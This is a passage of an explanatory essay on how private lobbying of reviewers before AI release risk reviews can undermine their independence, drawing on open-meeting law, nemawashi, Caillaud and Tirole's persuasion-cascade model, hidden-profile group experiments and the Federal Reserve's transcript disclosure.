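# Private negotiation before AI risk reviews and the independence of the reviewers

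## What a risk review decides and what happens before it meets

In a risk review, an AI developer decides whether to keep training a model, let its own staff use it, or release it to the public. Reviewers look at evidence about what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, then approve, change, delay or refuse the proposal. In the days before the review meeting, people who want the proposal approved often talk to the reviewers privately. Such talks happen in most organisations and can improve a proposal considerably, but they can also settle the outcome in advance, so that the meeting only confirms it.

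Suppose a company's risk committee is due to vote on a Monday on whether to release a new model. The release lead, who runs the team that wants to ship it, spends the week before talking to each of the five reviewers alone. On Monday the committee meets for twenty minutes and unanimously approves the release, on condition that the model stays off the live internet for its first month. The minutes record the documents, the condition and the vote. Someone reading them a year later, perhaps after an accident, could not tell whether all five reviewers had examined the evidence and agreed, or only one had and the rest had gone along.

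### Who does what in a review

The people who build a model know it best, but they also have deadlines to meet and reputations that depend on its release. A formal review is a scheduled, recorded step that puts the decision before people who have less to gain from approving the release.

Reviewers judge different things at different stages of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) pairs each stage with its own precautions: sealed-off test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use the model, and protection against misuse at scale once the public does. Some of the questions involve a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tests for capability levels that would meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. Deciding whether a result crosses such a level, and whether the safeguards are then good enough,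 still takes judgement.

The sponsor is the person or team seeking approval, here the release lead. The sponsor writes the proposal and usually produces most of the evidence. The reviewers are the people whose judgement or vote the review is meant to collect. A chair decides when the papers go out, who speaks and what goes in the record. The final decision-maker may not sit on the committee. Under the process in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, an internal advisory group reads the reports on capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. An executive who learns that five reviewers approved will treat that as stronger evidence than one approval, which is right if the five judged separately.

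The sponsor's papers are becoming more like legal briefs. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) continues. The company is working towards the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and concedes that AI models will be hard to fit to the standard of aviation or nuclear power. A safety case argues for approval, and part of a reviewer's job is to find where that argument fails. The person who wrote the safety case also talks it through with the reviewer before the review meets.

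### Four kinds of contact

Pre-meeting contact is any exchange about the proposal before the formal review, either between the sponsor and reviewers or among reviewers. The release lead's week included four kinds.

On Monday the reviewer for biological risk asked how many times the team had run its pathogen test and whether they had switched off the model's refusals first. The release lead gave the number, confirmed that the refusals had been off, and sent the logs. She gave the reviewer factual information and did not change the proposal.

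On Tuesday the security reviewer noticed that the team's monitor, a second model that checks the first for misconduct, read only the opening hour of each session, even though customers would leave the model working all day. The team extended the monitor and ran its tests again. This repaired the proposal, so the committee would vote on a better version than Monday's draft.

On Wednesday, a third reviewer bargained with the release lead over conditions. She distrusted the model's behaviour on live websites and offered her vote if the company kept it off the internet for a month. The release lead accepted. A bargain changes the proposal, as a repair does, but it can succeed without removing the fault because it only needs the reviewer's agreement. A month may be long enough to address the risk, or it may just be what two tired people could agree on at six in the evening. The other four reviewers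 will see the condition but may never hear how serious her concern was.

On Thursday she told the fourth reviewer that three colleagues were comfortable and asked whether she could rely on him. On Friday she messaged the fifth to say that four were in favour. Neither message mentioned the model. This is canvassing, which means contacting reviewers to learn or secure their votes. It can start a persuasion cascade, in which one reviewer's private approval leads the next to approve without examining the evidence.

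Real conversations mix these, and motives are hard to establish afterwards. California's open-meeting law draws a line that doesn't depend on motive. It bars a majority of a public board from deliberating through a series of private conversations, which the California Attorney General's *Bagley-Keene Open Meeting Act Guide* (2023) calls a "serial meeting". The conversations can form a chain, in which A speaks to B and B to C, or a wheel, in which one person, who need not be a member, speaks to each member separately. The guide's examples include a lawyer who polled the members of a local body before a meeting and a mediator who met college trustees one at a time. Staff may still answer members' questions privately, one member at a time, as long as they do not pass on another member's comments or position.

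By that test, the release lead was free to send her logs on Monday. She failed it on Thursday by reporting that three colleagues were comfortable. She would have failed it earlier if, after fixing the monitor, she had told the next reviewer that the security reviewer was now content. The test seems to work well for an AI developer's committee too, even though the legislature wrote the law to let the public watch and take part in the work of Californian public boards, rather than to keep reviewers' judgements separate. It works because passing on positions is how one reviewer's view comes to influence another's.

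### What it takes to be independent

Calling a reviewer independent can mean any of three things:

- freedom from the sponsor's rewards and penalties, such as promotion or next year's contract;
- the reviewer's own access to the evidence, without the sponsor choosing what to show;
- a judgement formed before hearing how the others lean.

Thursday's conversation damaged only the reviewer's separate judgement. He had nothing to gain from the release and could open every log, but he heard the count before he had made up his mind. If the release lead had instead given Monday's reviewer a tidy summary and kept the logs, that reviewer would still have formed a view without knowing anyone else's, but from evidence the sponsor had picked. And if she had mentioned to the security reviewer that his name had come up for a senior post, the possible reward would have compromised his independence, however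 thoroughly he had read the file.

Repair can also make a reviewer less impartial, though less noticeably. A reviewer who helped to design the longer monitor has some pride in it by the following week and is probably a worse judge of whether it works. That pride biases the reviewer toward approval, as a reward from the sponsor would.

The same split applies to outside assessors, organisations other than the developer that test a model or check the developer's risk claims. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four such organisations would work inside the company. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which address rewards. The complaints that followed were about limits on access, which would apply even to an assessor with nothing to gain from OpenAI. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety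 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches the assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

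Von Arx wants the interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing". This is an argument for private contact, made by the side that worries about independence. A reviewer who had no conversations before the vote could not be canvassed, but would depend entirely on the sponsor's papers.

### Nemawashi and its critics

The best-known defence of talking first comes from Japan, where companies practise nemawashi, the habit of consulting everyone concerned before a formal decision. The word is a gardening term for working round a tree's roots before moving it. Toyota UK's *What is nemawashi?* describes it as the first step of a decision, in which the company shares information about what it may do and asks employees for their opinions. Japan Intercultural Consulting's *Defining nemawashi* describes a practice closer to the release lead's week, with one-on-one discussions with each member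 of the group that will decide, usually before a formal meeting. These may happen over lunch, on a golf course or in a hallway. According to the same source, a careful practitioner continues until they have spoken with all the likely key influencers.

Defenders of private negotiation say it brings out problems while they are still easy to fix. Globis' *Nemawashi in Japanese culture* tells of a manager named Warren, who joined Toyota and found that it spent nine to ten months planning a new production process, while American competitors spent about three. Engineers and line workers went over the details before a proposal reached management, and Toyota then had smoother launches and fewer errors. This is one man's experience, retold to illustrate a lesson, and Toyota differed from its rivals in many other ways. The story is also mostly about how the people who would have to run the process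 fixed problems in the plan. It does not show that finding out beforehand how managers would vote did any good.

Private talk also spares people from losing face. According to Japan Intercultural Consulting, a senior person who first hears of a proposal in the meeting may feel ignored and reject it for that reason alone, and people speak more frankly one-on-one than in front of the whole group. This is plausible outside Japan too. A reviewer who half understands a statistical test will ask about it more readily in private than in front of four colleagues, and a release lead can admit a weak result more easily to one person than to five.

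Private negotiation may shorten meetings, but it takes up hours in the preceding weeks. Cultural Atlas' *Japanese Culture* describes consensus-building as slow, with the gain coming later, when people carry out a decision they already know. Toyota's ten months fit that account. There is almost no research on whether private negotiation also makes meetings better. *Premeeting Communication* (Allen, Lehmann-Willenbrock and Rogelberg, 2015) found only two studies of talk before meetings. In one, by Allen, Lehmann-Willenbrock and Landowski, small talk predicted how effective people found a meeting, but talk to prepare for the meeting did not. That result doesn't support the defenders of private negotiation, although it is only weak evidence about a week of private visits, because the study measured correlations at a single point in time and covered chat as people arrive.

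In 2014 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, issued a recommendation that set out the arguments for and against private contact between officials and interested outsiders while an agency writes a rule. ACUS said that face-to-face meetings allow more candour and satisfy people's natural wish to feel heard, and that an agency may have no other way to learn some sensitive facts. Someone reviewing AI risks might likewise learn only in private about an unpatched security flaw or an incident that embarrassed a colleague.

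The harms on the ACUS list summarize the critics' case: some people get more access than others, decision-makers may rely on information that never enters the record, and people who would dispute that information get no chance to reply. In the invented company, the release lead had five private conversations, while an engineer who thought the pathogen test was too easy had none and would not have known what to rebut. If the committee had in effect decided by Friday night, Monday's meeting only formalized the decision, and there are no minutes of the discussions that led to it.

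Some critics distrust even conversations that seem harmless. The California Attorney General's *The Brown Act* (2003), a guide to the open-meeting law for local bodies, acknowledged a need for confidential candour but found that the legislature had chosen public access. In a passage reprinted in the First Amendment Coalition's *Asked and Answered* (2009), the Attorney General included conversations that clarify a member's understanding of an issue, or ease a compromise, among those that help to build agreement before a meeting. On that reading, Monday's exchange about test runs is already part of the decision. This view has some merit, since facts do change votes, but a reviewer who may not ask how many times the team ran a test will have to vote without knowing. The staff-briefing exception in the 2023 guide to the parallel law for state bodies looks like the better rule for a technical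 committee.

The timing of private contact also matters. ACUS wanted no restrictions on it before an agency publishes its proposed rule, when talks help to gather facts and improve the draft, and thought the danger was greatest after the public comment period closes. The parallel with a release lead is loose, because the recommendation doesn't cover talks between an agency's own staff and its decision-makers. Even so, a flaw that a reviewer raises two months before the vote can lead to new tests, whereas by the Friday before the vote little can be changed except people's opinions.

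The two sides' underlying disagreement is about what the meeting is for. Rochelle Kopp of Japan Intercultural Consulting, whom Bain & Company quotes approvingly, describes nemawashi as a way "to avoid the public display of differences of opinion". That may be kind and do little harm when a factory is about to install a new line. In a risk review, the final decision-maker needs to know about those differences, so a process that keeps them out of view removes evidence, even if everyone involved behaved well.

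The main question about any review is therefore whether the proposal or the reviewers' votes changed before the meeting. Often both change, and reviewers have good reason to change their votes when the sponsor has fixed a fault or produced a missing log. At the invented company, the proposal changed on Tuesday, when monitoring was extended. The release lead gained two votes on Thursday and Friday, although the model, the safeguards and the evidence had not changed since Wednesday night.

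## How private persuasion works on a committee

The reviewer who approved on Friday, after hearing that four colleagues were in favour, may have acted sensibly. Reading a long safety file takes days. If a colleague with similar worries has read it and come away satisfied, that is real evidence about the AI model, and a busy reviewer might reasonably rely on it. *Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) presents an economic model based on this idea, in which a sponsor who needs a committee's approval chooses whom to brief and in what order. The model shows which reviewers the sponsor would prefer to brief and what the others lose as a result. But it assumes that reviewers draw correct conclusions from each other's votes. Psychologists' experiments on small groups provide the best evidence of what real people do once they hear how their colleagues lean.

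### When a reviewer approves without reading

In the simplest case, one reviewer decides alone. If she approves the proposal, she will either gain G or lose L, and refusing leaves her at zero. In a release review, G could stand for a useful product that causes no trouble, and L for an accident she would have wanted to prevent. Before examining anything, she puts the probability of a gain at p. She can also examine the sponsor's report, which takes time and effort that she values at c, and learn for certain whether she would gain or lose.

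Examining is worth pG − c to her, because she will approve only if she finds a gain. Approving unexamined is worth pG − (1 − p)L, because she then takes the losses along with the gains. Comparing these values with each other, and with the zero she gets from refusing, gives three thresholds:

- She would rather examine than refuse if pG − c is at least zero, which means p ≥ c/G.
- She would rather approve unexamined than refuse if pG − (1 − p)L is at least zero, which means p ≥ L/(G + L).
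- She will not bother to examine, even with the report in her hands, if the loss that examining would save her, (1 − p)L, is no more than c. That means p ≥ 1 − c/L.

If G is 1, L is 4 and c is 0.1, a bad approval hurts four times as much as a good one helps, and the thresholds are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.975.

Suppose a reviewer has a 90% chance of approving once she has read the report. She would like to read it, because reading is worth 0.8 to her and approving unread only 0.5, but the sponsor decides whether she gets it. If the sponsor asks for her vote without showing her the report, she will still approve, because 0.5 is more than the zero she gets from refusing. The sponsor then has a certain yes instead of a 90% chance of one. The working-paper version, *Consensus building* (2007), gives the full derivation and shows that the sponsor gains from handing over the report only when the reviewer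 would otherwise refuse.

### Briefing the friendlier of two reviewers

Now suppose that two reviewers must both approve. The friendlier one starts at 0.7 and the sceptic at 0.6. Both are below 0.8, so neither will approve without reading the report, but either will read it if asked. Suppose also that whatever benefits the sceptic benefits the friendlier reviewer too, perhaps because the sceptic shares all her worries and has one more of his own.

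Suppose the sponsor briefs only the friendlier reviewer. With probability 0.7 she finds that she would gain, and approves. The sceptic hears of her approval. She approves in 70 cases out of 100, and 60 of those are good for him as well, so his probability of gaining rises from 0.6 to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. This is above the 0.8 he needs to approve, so he approves without opening the file. This is called a persuasion cascade, and the proposal passes with probability 0.7. If the sponsor had briefed the sceptic instead, the friendlier reviewer could safely have followed him, and the proposal would have passed with probability 0.6.

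The difference of 0.1 consists entirely of proposals that suit her and harm him. Here is what each of them can expect:

| Who examines | Friendlier reviewer | Sceptic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendlier reviewer | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Sceptic | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 1.1 |

As a pair, the reviewers would prefer that the sceptic examine the report. The friendlier reviewer does equally well either way, so the sceptic bears the whole loss from the sponsor's choice. He isn't being fooled, because without having seen the report he gets 0.2 by following her and nothing by refusing.

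For any numbers that allow either arrangement, the reviewers' joint loss is the gap between their starting probabilities multiplied by L − G, here 0.1 × 3. The loss grows as accidents get worse, but in this model a cascade happens only if the sceptic thinks the stakes are moderate. If L were above 6, he would need a probability of more than 0.86 before approving unread, and the sponsor would have to brief him.

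If the two reviewers' benefits are independent, her approval tells him nothing. Both must read, and the chance of approval is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. Most pairs of reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes. Caillaud and Tirole describe the middle ground with a number, ρ, which is the probability that the two sets of interests line up as in the first case instead of being independent. With the same two reviewers, the sponsor's best plan changes as ρ rises:

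| Overlap of interests (ρ) | Who examines | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Both | 0.42, rising towards 0.48 |
| From 1/3 to just under 7/9 | Sceptic only | 0.6 |
| 7/9 and above | Friendlier reviewer only | 0.7 |

The sponsor does best with reviewers who think alike. In the model, more overlap in their concerns never hurts the sponsor, as long as each reviewer's starting probability stays fixed. If the reviewers' concerns conflict, so that good news for one is bad news for the other, a sceptic who starts below 0.8 always has to read the file himself.

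The same reasoning identifies one person to brief on a larger committee. Suppose the release lead's five reviewers start at 0.9, 0.8, 0.72, 0.66 and 0.6, with interests lined up as before, and all five must approve. She should brief the one at 0.72. If that reviewer approves, the most reluctant colleague moves to 0.6/0.72, about 0.83, and approves too, as do the other three. The minutes would then show five approvals, though only one reviewer had read the file. Briefing the reviewer at 0.8 would raise the most reluctant one only to 0.75, which isn't enough. Caillaud and Tirole call the person to brief the "informational pivot", meaning the most favourable reviewer whose approval would still persuade the others. This reviewer usually doesn't have the deciding vote.

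### Enthusiasts, extra vetoes and secret briefings

A reviewer known to be enthusiastic can't help the sponsor persuade the others. If she starts above 0.975, she doesn't read the report, so her approval gives them no information about its contents. Even well below that level, a more favourable starting view can hurt the sponsor. If the friendlier reviewer starts at 0.76 instead of 0.7, her approval is less surprising and moves the sceptic only to about 0.79. The sponsor must then brief him, and the chance of approval drops to 0.6. A sponsor can therefore lose by making the proposal more attractive to someone who already likes it. In private meetings, the sponsor gains most by citing the support of a reviewer everybody knew had doubts.

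Extra vetoes can also work in the sponsor's favour. Suppose the report is so laborious to read that c is 0.65, and nobody below 0.65 will examine it. If the sceptic decides alone, he will neither read nor approve, and the proposal fails. If the friendlier colleague also has a veto, she is just willing to read at 0.7, and he follows if she approves, so the chance of approval rises from zero to 0.7. Adding the sceptic to a committee that consisted only of her, however, would have gained the sponsor nothing. If a company draws its reviewers from a pool in which half are willing to read, a single reviewer will be willing half the time, and at least one of two will be willing three quarters of the time. Where several executives each hold a veto, the number of vetoes is therefore a poor guide to how many people will examine the evidence.

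Oddly, a sponsor can win approval more often by keeping her briefings secret and sometimes briefing nobody. Suppose two reviewers both start at 0.7 and have the same interests. If the sponsor openly briefs one of them, she gets approval with probability 0.7. If neither reviewer knows whether the other has been briefed, she can brief nobody about 41% of the time and raise that probability to about 0.82. Each unbriefed reviewer votes yes because the other may well have read the report. The release lead created the same uncertainty on Thursday by saying that three colleagues were "comfortable" without saying which of them had opened a log.

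The trick fails if the reviewers ask each other before the vote who has read the report, so a ban on all talk among reviewers would protect a sponsor who used it. The question also seems compatible with the Californian rule against passing on members' positions, because a reviewer can answer it without revealing how she will vote.

Reviewers also often gain from more contact with the sponsor. Two reviewers at 0.9 with identical interests will both approve without reading the report if the sponsor asks them to, and each can expect 0.5. If they could insist that one of them got the report, she could expect 0.8 and her colleague 0.9. Caillaud and Tirole prove that reviewers never gain by cutting off the sponsor's contact with any of them, provided that the reviewers are alike or that the gain from a good approval exceeds the loss from a bad one. Safety reviews probably meet neither condition.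 In the example with the sceptic, forbidding the sponsor to brief the friendlier reviewer would raise the pair's joint payoff from 0.8 to 1.1. Requiring the sponsor to brief the sceptic first would have the same effect without forbidding any contact.

### Where AI reviews depart from the model

All these results assume that the sponsor can withhold the report but cannot alter it, and that anyone who reads it learns exactly whether the proposal is good for them. An AI developer's file rarely meets these conditions. The sponsor's team chose most of the tests and wrote the summary, and may not know what the tests missed.

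Suppose a gap in the example's file leads the friendlier reviewer to also approve a third of the proposals that would harm her. She now approves with probability 0.8 instead of 0.7. Only 0.6 of that comes from proposals that are good for the sceptic, so after she approves, he should put the chance that the proposal is good for him at 0.75 and refuse to follow her. If he doesn't know about the gap, he will follow her anyway, and his expected payoff will be 0.6 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.2, which is worse than if he had refused. Reading the file himself might not help, since he could miss the same gap.

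Caillaud and Tirole assume that the sponsor is the only source of information and has no rival, and they leave competing advocates to later work. At the invented company, the engineer who thought the pathogen test was too easy would have been a competing advocate if anyone had arranged for the reviewers to hear that view. The sponsor also has less influence over a reviewer who can run her own tests, because the sponsor can no longer keep her ignorant by withholding the report.

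Reviewers on an AI committee also tend to specialise in different risks, and the biological-risk reviewer's approval is little evidence that the AI model's weights are secure against theft. This is close to the case of independent benefits, in which rational reviewers all read for themselves and no cascade can start. If specialists follow each other anyway, they must be treating a colleague's approval as evidence on questions she never examined. The theoretical model doesn't allow for that mistake, so understanding it requires evidence of how people behave.

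### Facts that only one person holds

Psychologists study group decisions with a task called a hidden profile. Everyone in the group knows some of the facts, but each remaining fact is known to only one member, and the group can identify the best option only by pooling what its members know. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each person therefore leans towards guilty, but together they know three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones, so they might well acquit if they shared everything.

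A week of separate briefings can leave each reviewer with evidence the others lack. At the invented company, the security reviewer knew about the original gap in the monitoring, and the third reviewer knew why she distrusted the model on live websites. They may not have shared either fact with anyone else. In Caillaud and Tirole's model, one careful reader can find out whether a proposal is good because all the evidence is in one report, but when the evidence is scattered across five people, no single reader has enough of it.

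Groups are bad at pooling facts that are scattered among their members. In the first experiment on this, by Stasser and Titus in 1985, 83% of groups chose the best option when everyone had all the facts, and 18% did when the facts were scattered. Lu and colleagues later did a meta-analysis of 65 studies, which found, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when facts were scattered than when everyone had them all. Larger groups talked longer and spent a larger share of the time on facts everybody already knew. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports that groups still mostly chose the worse option when participants were paid and given common goals.

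The failure has several causes. Groups tend to bargain over the preferences people arrived with instead of going through the facts. Also, a fact known to three people has three chances of coming up, compared with one for a fact known to a single person. In a large German experiment reported in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), groups brought up 79% of the facts that all members knew, but only 55% of those that a single member held. In *Process gains in group decision making*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011) concluded that discussions suffered mainly because groups shared too few facts of any kind, and less because they favoured familiar ones.

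### What hearing the count does

The study most relevant to private canvassing is *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010). It reports four experiments, and in the first three the participants never met. According to *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences* (Jarrett, 2010), each participant first read some information about job candidates. Some were then told which candidates the other group members preferred. Finally, everyone received all the information the other members had, so every participant had what they needed to find the best candidate.

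People who had heard the other members' preferences were less likely to find the best candidate. A memory test suggested that this was because they had paid less attention to the new information. The first two experiments ruled out two other explanations, that people were defending their own position and that the preferences were one more thing to keep in mind. In the third, hearing the preferences made decisions worse even when one of the other members favoured the best candidate. In the fourth, 180 students talked face to face in 60 groups of three, and the groups that began by exchanging preferences again did worse.

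Caillaud and Tirole's economic model leaves out this effect, because its reviewers either examine the report fully or don't examine it at all. In these experiments, people did go through the evidence, but hearing how others leaned made them read it less well. A reviewer who hears the count before opening the file may therefore read it less well than she otherwise would have, even if she is conscientious. The experimenters made up the preferences in the first three experiments, so an untrue count can also have this effect. The release lead's "three colleagues are comfortable" would have had its effect whether or not it was accurate, as long as the reviewer believed it.

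Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation*, studied how people judge new facts after learning that they are in the majority. The 120 students took part in groups of four and expected to choose between two job candidates together. After stating a first preference, some heard that two of the other three agreed with them, some that all three disagreed, and some heard nothing. They then read three further sheets, on which most of the new facts went against their first choice. Students who believed they were in the majority discounted those facts more readily than students who believed they stood alone, and were less likely to switch to the better candidate.

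In the same study, some participants were told that the task had a demonstrably right answer. This made them fairer to unwelcome facts, but only when they knew nothing about the others' preferences. A chair's reminder that a safety threshold is a matter of evidence may therefore have little effect if reviewers have already heard how many of their colleagues support each position.

But keeping the count quiet would not be enough. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, showed that people cling to their first preference even when they see every fact and are not influenced by anyone else's opinion. They rate facts that fit the preference as better. Comparing these individuals with real groups, the researchers estimated that almost half of all groups would still fail if they exchanged everything relevant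 and coordinated perfectly. This complicates the case for having reviewers write sealed first judgements, because writing down a verdict could make a person more attached to it. A reviewer who has heard only the sponsor's half of the evidence is also poorly placed to form even a sealed first view.

Competition seems to make people cling more to their first view. In two studies by Toma, Gilles and Butera, participants read about a car accident and then read a discussion that contained all the facts. They stuck to their first view more when the experimenters presented the discussion as competitive than when they presented it as cooperative. If a sponsor privately argues for approval, a reviewer who was inclined to say no may likewise cling more to that view.

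### Disagreement as a remedy

If agreement in advance makes people inattentive, real disagreement might make them pay more attention. When Stasser and Titus tested this in 1985, groups designed to contain two factions did no better than groups designed to agree (12% against 24%). However, they tried to create disagreement by giving members different facts, and at most 15 of 57 groups ended up with the intended preferences.

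Schulz-Hardt and colleagues avoided the problem by asking people what they preferred before forming the groups. Each of their 135 three-student groups chose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. In most groups, the researchers distributed these facts so that each member's information made the best candidate look mediocre.

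| Group | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| Facts scattered, all preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Facts scattered, members preferred different wrong candidates | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Facts scattered, members disagreed and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Surprisingly, some groups in the third row found the right answer even though no member started with it, apparently because they had to argue. Groups that disagreed at the start talked for about 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the facts, compared with about 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. In one group that agreed, the members told each other whom they preferred and picked that candidate without mentioning any facts. A release meeting could go the same way if a week of canvassing has already brought the reviewers into agreement.

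In this experiment, a lone dissenter helped as much as a three-way split. That result isn't settled, because in an earlier study by the same researchers, half of the fully divided groups succeeded, compared with only 5% of those with one dissenter. But the divided groups in that study always included someone who favoured the right answer, so their success may not have come from disagreement itself.

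These findings seem to conflict with the ones on hearing preferences, because dissent helps only if someone voices it, and voicing it tells everyone how a colleague leans. The order of discussion most likely explains the difference. People who hear positions first pay less attention to the facts, while people who discover during an argument that they disagree bring out more facts. That would favour a meeting in which reviewers report what they know before saying how they would vote. Jarrett draws a similar lesson, and quotes Mojzisch as estimating that nine in ten group discussions start with preferences instead.

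A selective count of approvals can also hide a reviewer's doubts. On Friday the release lead reported four approvals but left out that one of the four distrusted the model on live websites and had agreed only because of a condition. If she had mentioned this, the fifth reviewer would have known there was something to argue about.

When everyone agrees, a chair can appoint someone to object, though the evidence for this practice is weaker than its popularity suggests. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they had more personal friction, and the gain may be smaller when the right answer is harder to see. Nicholson (2019) notes in *Moving the Frame Forward* that groups still struggle with hidden profiles despite a range of attempts to help them. In her studies, decisions improved when people used a mental exercise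 she had based on the premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and work out why. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that genuine dissent can also lead to longer meetings, less cohesion and members withdrawing from the task. These problems will matter more for a committee that meets every few weeks than for three student participants who never see each other again.

### From students to expert reviewers

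Nearly all of this evidence comes from students choosing imaginary job candidates, but experienced board members did about as badly on a similar task. *Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021) studied 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, who were paid and trained for the role. In groups of three, they chose a manager from three candidates. Eight other board members who saw all the facts had each picked the best candidate without difficulty. When the facts were divided among the members of each group, only eight of the 42 groups that reached a unanimous decision (19%) chose the best candidate, compared with 18% in the 1985 study of students.

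In 35 of the 42 groups, at least two members preferred the same candidate before anyone spoke, and 29 of those groups chose that candidate, so discussion apparently made no difference to the choice in most of them. Members were fairly confident in their decisions, but their confidence was not significantly related to whether they were right. Groups that decided faster were more confident.

The researchers gave half of the groups a procedure to follow, either a table of strengths and weaknesses to fill in or an assigned candidate for each member to speak for. Three of the 21 groups with a procedure chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 without one. Yet the groups with a procedure felt they had weighed the pros and cons better. An AI developer that adds a form to its release meeting could similarly end up with more satisfied reviewers and a more convincing record, but no better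 decisions.

The board members' results also cast doubt on disagreement as a remedy. In seven groups, each member preferred a different one of the three candidates, so one member of each group must have preferred the best candidate, yet all seven groups chose wrongly. Among the German students, groups that disagreed and had a member who preferred the best candidate chose correctly 62% of the time. Seven groups is a very small sample, but if the true success rate were even one half, all seven would fail less than 1% of the time. The conditions probably explain much of the gap. The board members had fifteen minutes, and nobody told them that they held different facts. The students had no fixed time limit and knew from their instructions that each of them held unique information.

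That difference gives some reason to expect a well-run risk review to do better than the experimental groups. Its reviewers can have weeks to work and can keep the logs open during the meeting, whereas the experimenters took the information sheets away. They also know that the security reviewer has looked at things the others haven't. But specialist knowledge alone doesn't solve the problem. *Zoom and its Discontents*, an article on decisions in children's heart care, cites research in which clinical teams meeting face to face made more wrong diagnoses when the relevant facts were divided among their members.

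The experiments are biased because their designers arrange the facts so that first impressions mislead. When most reviewers are right from the start, following the majority gives the correct answer quickly. The failure rates therefore show how badly groups do when only one person has the decisive fact, but they don't measure how often that happens among a developer's reviewers. Real release decisions also have no known correct answer to check them against. If five reviewers approve a model and no accident follows, they may have judged well or been lucky.

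The experiments also had no sponsor seeking approval. An experimenter who did not care which candidate won decided what the German students heard about the others' preferences. A release lead chooses which reviewer to visit first, which colleague's approval to mention and which doubt to leave out. Caillaud and Tirole's model describes how someone would make those choices to win approval, and the experiments suggest that even the reviewers who then read the file will read it less carefully. No experiment has yet tested what happens when a sponsor who wants approval visits experts one at a time before they meet.

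## The Federal Reserve's rate committee after its transcripts became public

The US central bank provides closer evidence on the case psychologists have not tested than any laboratory study does. In the 1990s its chairman visited colleagues one at a time before they voted on his interest-rate proposals, and verbatim transcripts show what they then said in the meeting. The transcripts also cover earlier years, when members believed outsiders would never read them.

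The Federal Open Market Committee sets the main US short-term interest rate and meets about eight times a year. Its meetings bring together seven governors, who work in Washington and whom the US president appoints with the Senate's approval, and the twelve presidents of the regional reserve banks. All nineteen speak, but only twelve vote at any one meeting: the governors, the president of the New York bank and four of the other presidents in rotation. The chair proposes a rate and the majority decides, so the chair both sponsors the proposal and helps review it.

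Committee members disagree more than their votes suggest. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, studied 5,570 recommendations that members made between 1970 and 2008. In 22% of them, the member preferred a different decision from the final one, but only 7% of formal votes were against the final decision.

### How the debates became public

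Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and nearly all members believed staff then wiped the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, disclosed that staff had transcribed the tapes and kept the transcripts. The committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and a few months later it agreed to publish all future ones after a five-year delay. It had always published its votes, so the change made public only what members said in the meetings.

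Greenspan had argued against publication. He told Congress that members needed to try out half-formed ideas, and he feared that the public record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" (quoted in Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018, *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*). He also predicted that members would start to talk one-on-one before meetings, with "public meetings merely announcing already agreed-upon positions". *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) examines whether he was right.

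The main account comes from Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002. Meyer wrote in his memoir that Greenspan canvassed the governors before meetings, visiting them to make sure he had the votes for his proposal. Greenspan later gave up the visits and instead told the governors which way he was leaning at a board meeting the day before the full committee met. Meyer remembered these board meetings as "a serious exchange of ideas", whereas at the formal meeting members mostly read out prepared statements. He had heard that members spoke more spontaneously before they learned that the transcripts would become public. The reserve bank presidents were not part of the governors' private discussions.

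Members also influenced the chairman. Alan Blinder, another former governor, wrote that even a dominant chairman would sometimes shift his proposal to keep the support of wavering members. Discussions before the meeting therefore sometimes changed the proposal as well as the votes, though such changes may have been concessions to win votes rather than corrections of flaws.

### Why experts prefer to disagree in private

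Swank and colleagues explain the private talks with a theory about reputation. They assume that committee members are experts who want to make the right decision but also to look competent. Outsiders cannot quickly tell whether a decision was right, so they judge members by whether they agree with each other. Competent experts would all read the economy correctly, so a disagreement shows that at least one member got it wrong.

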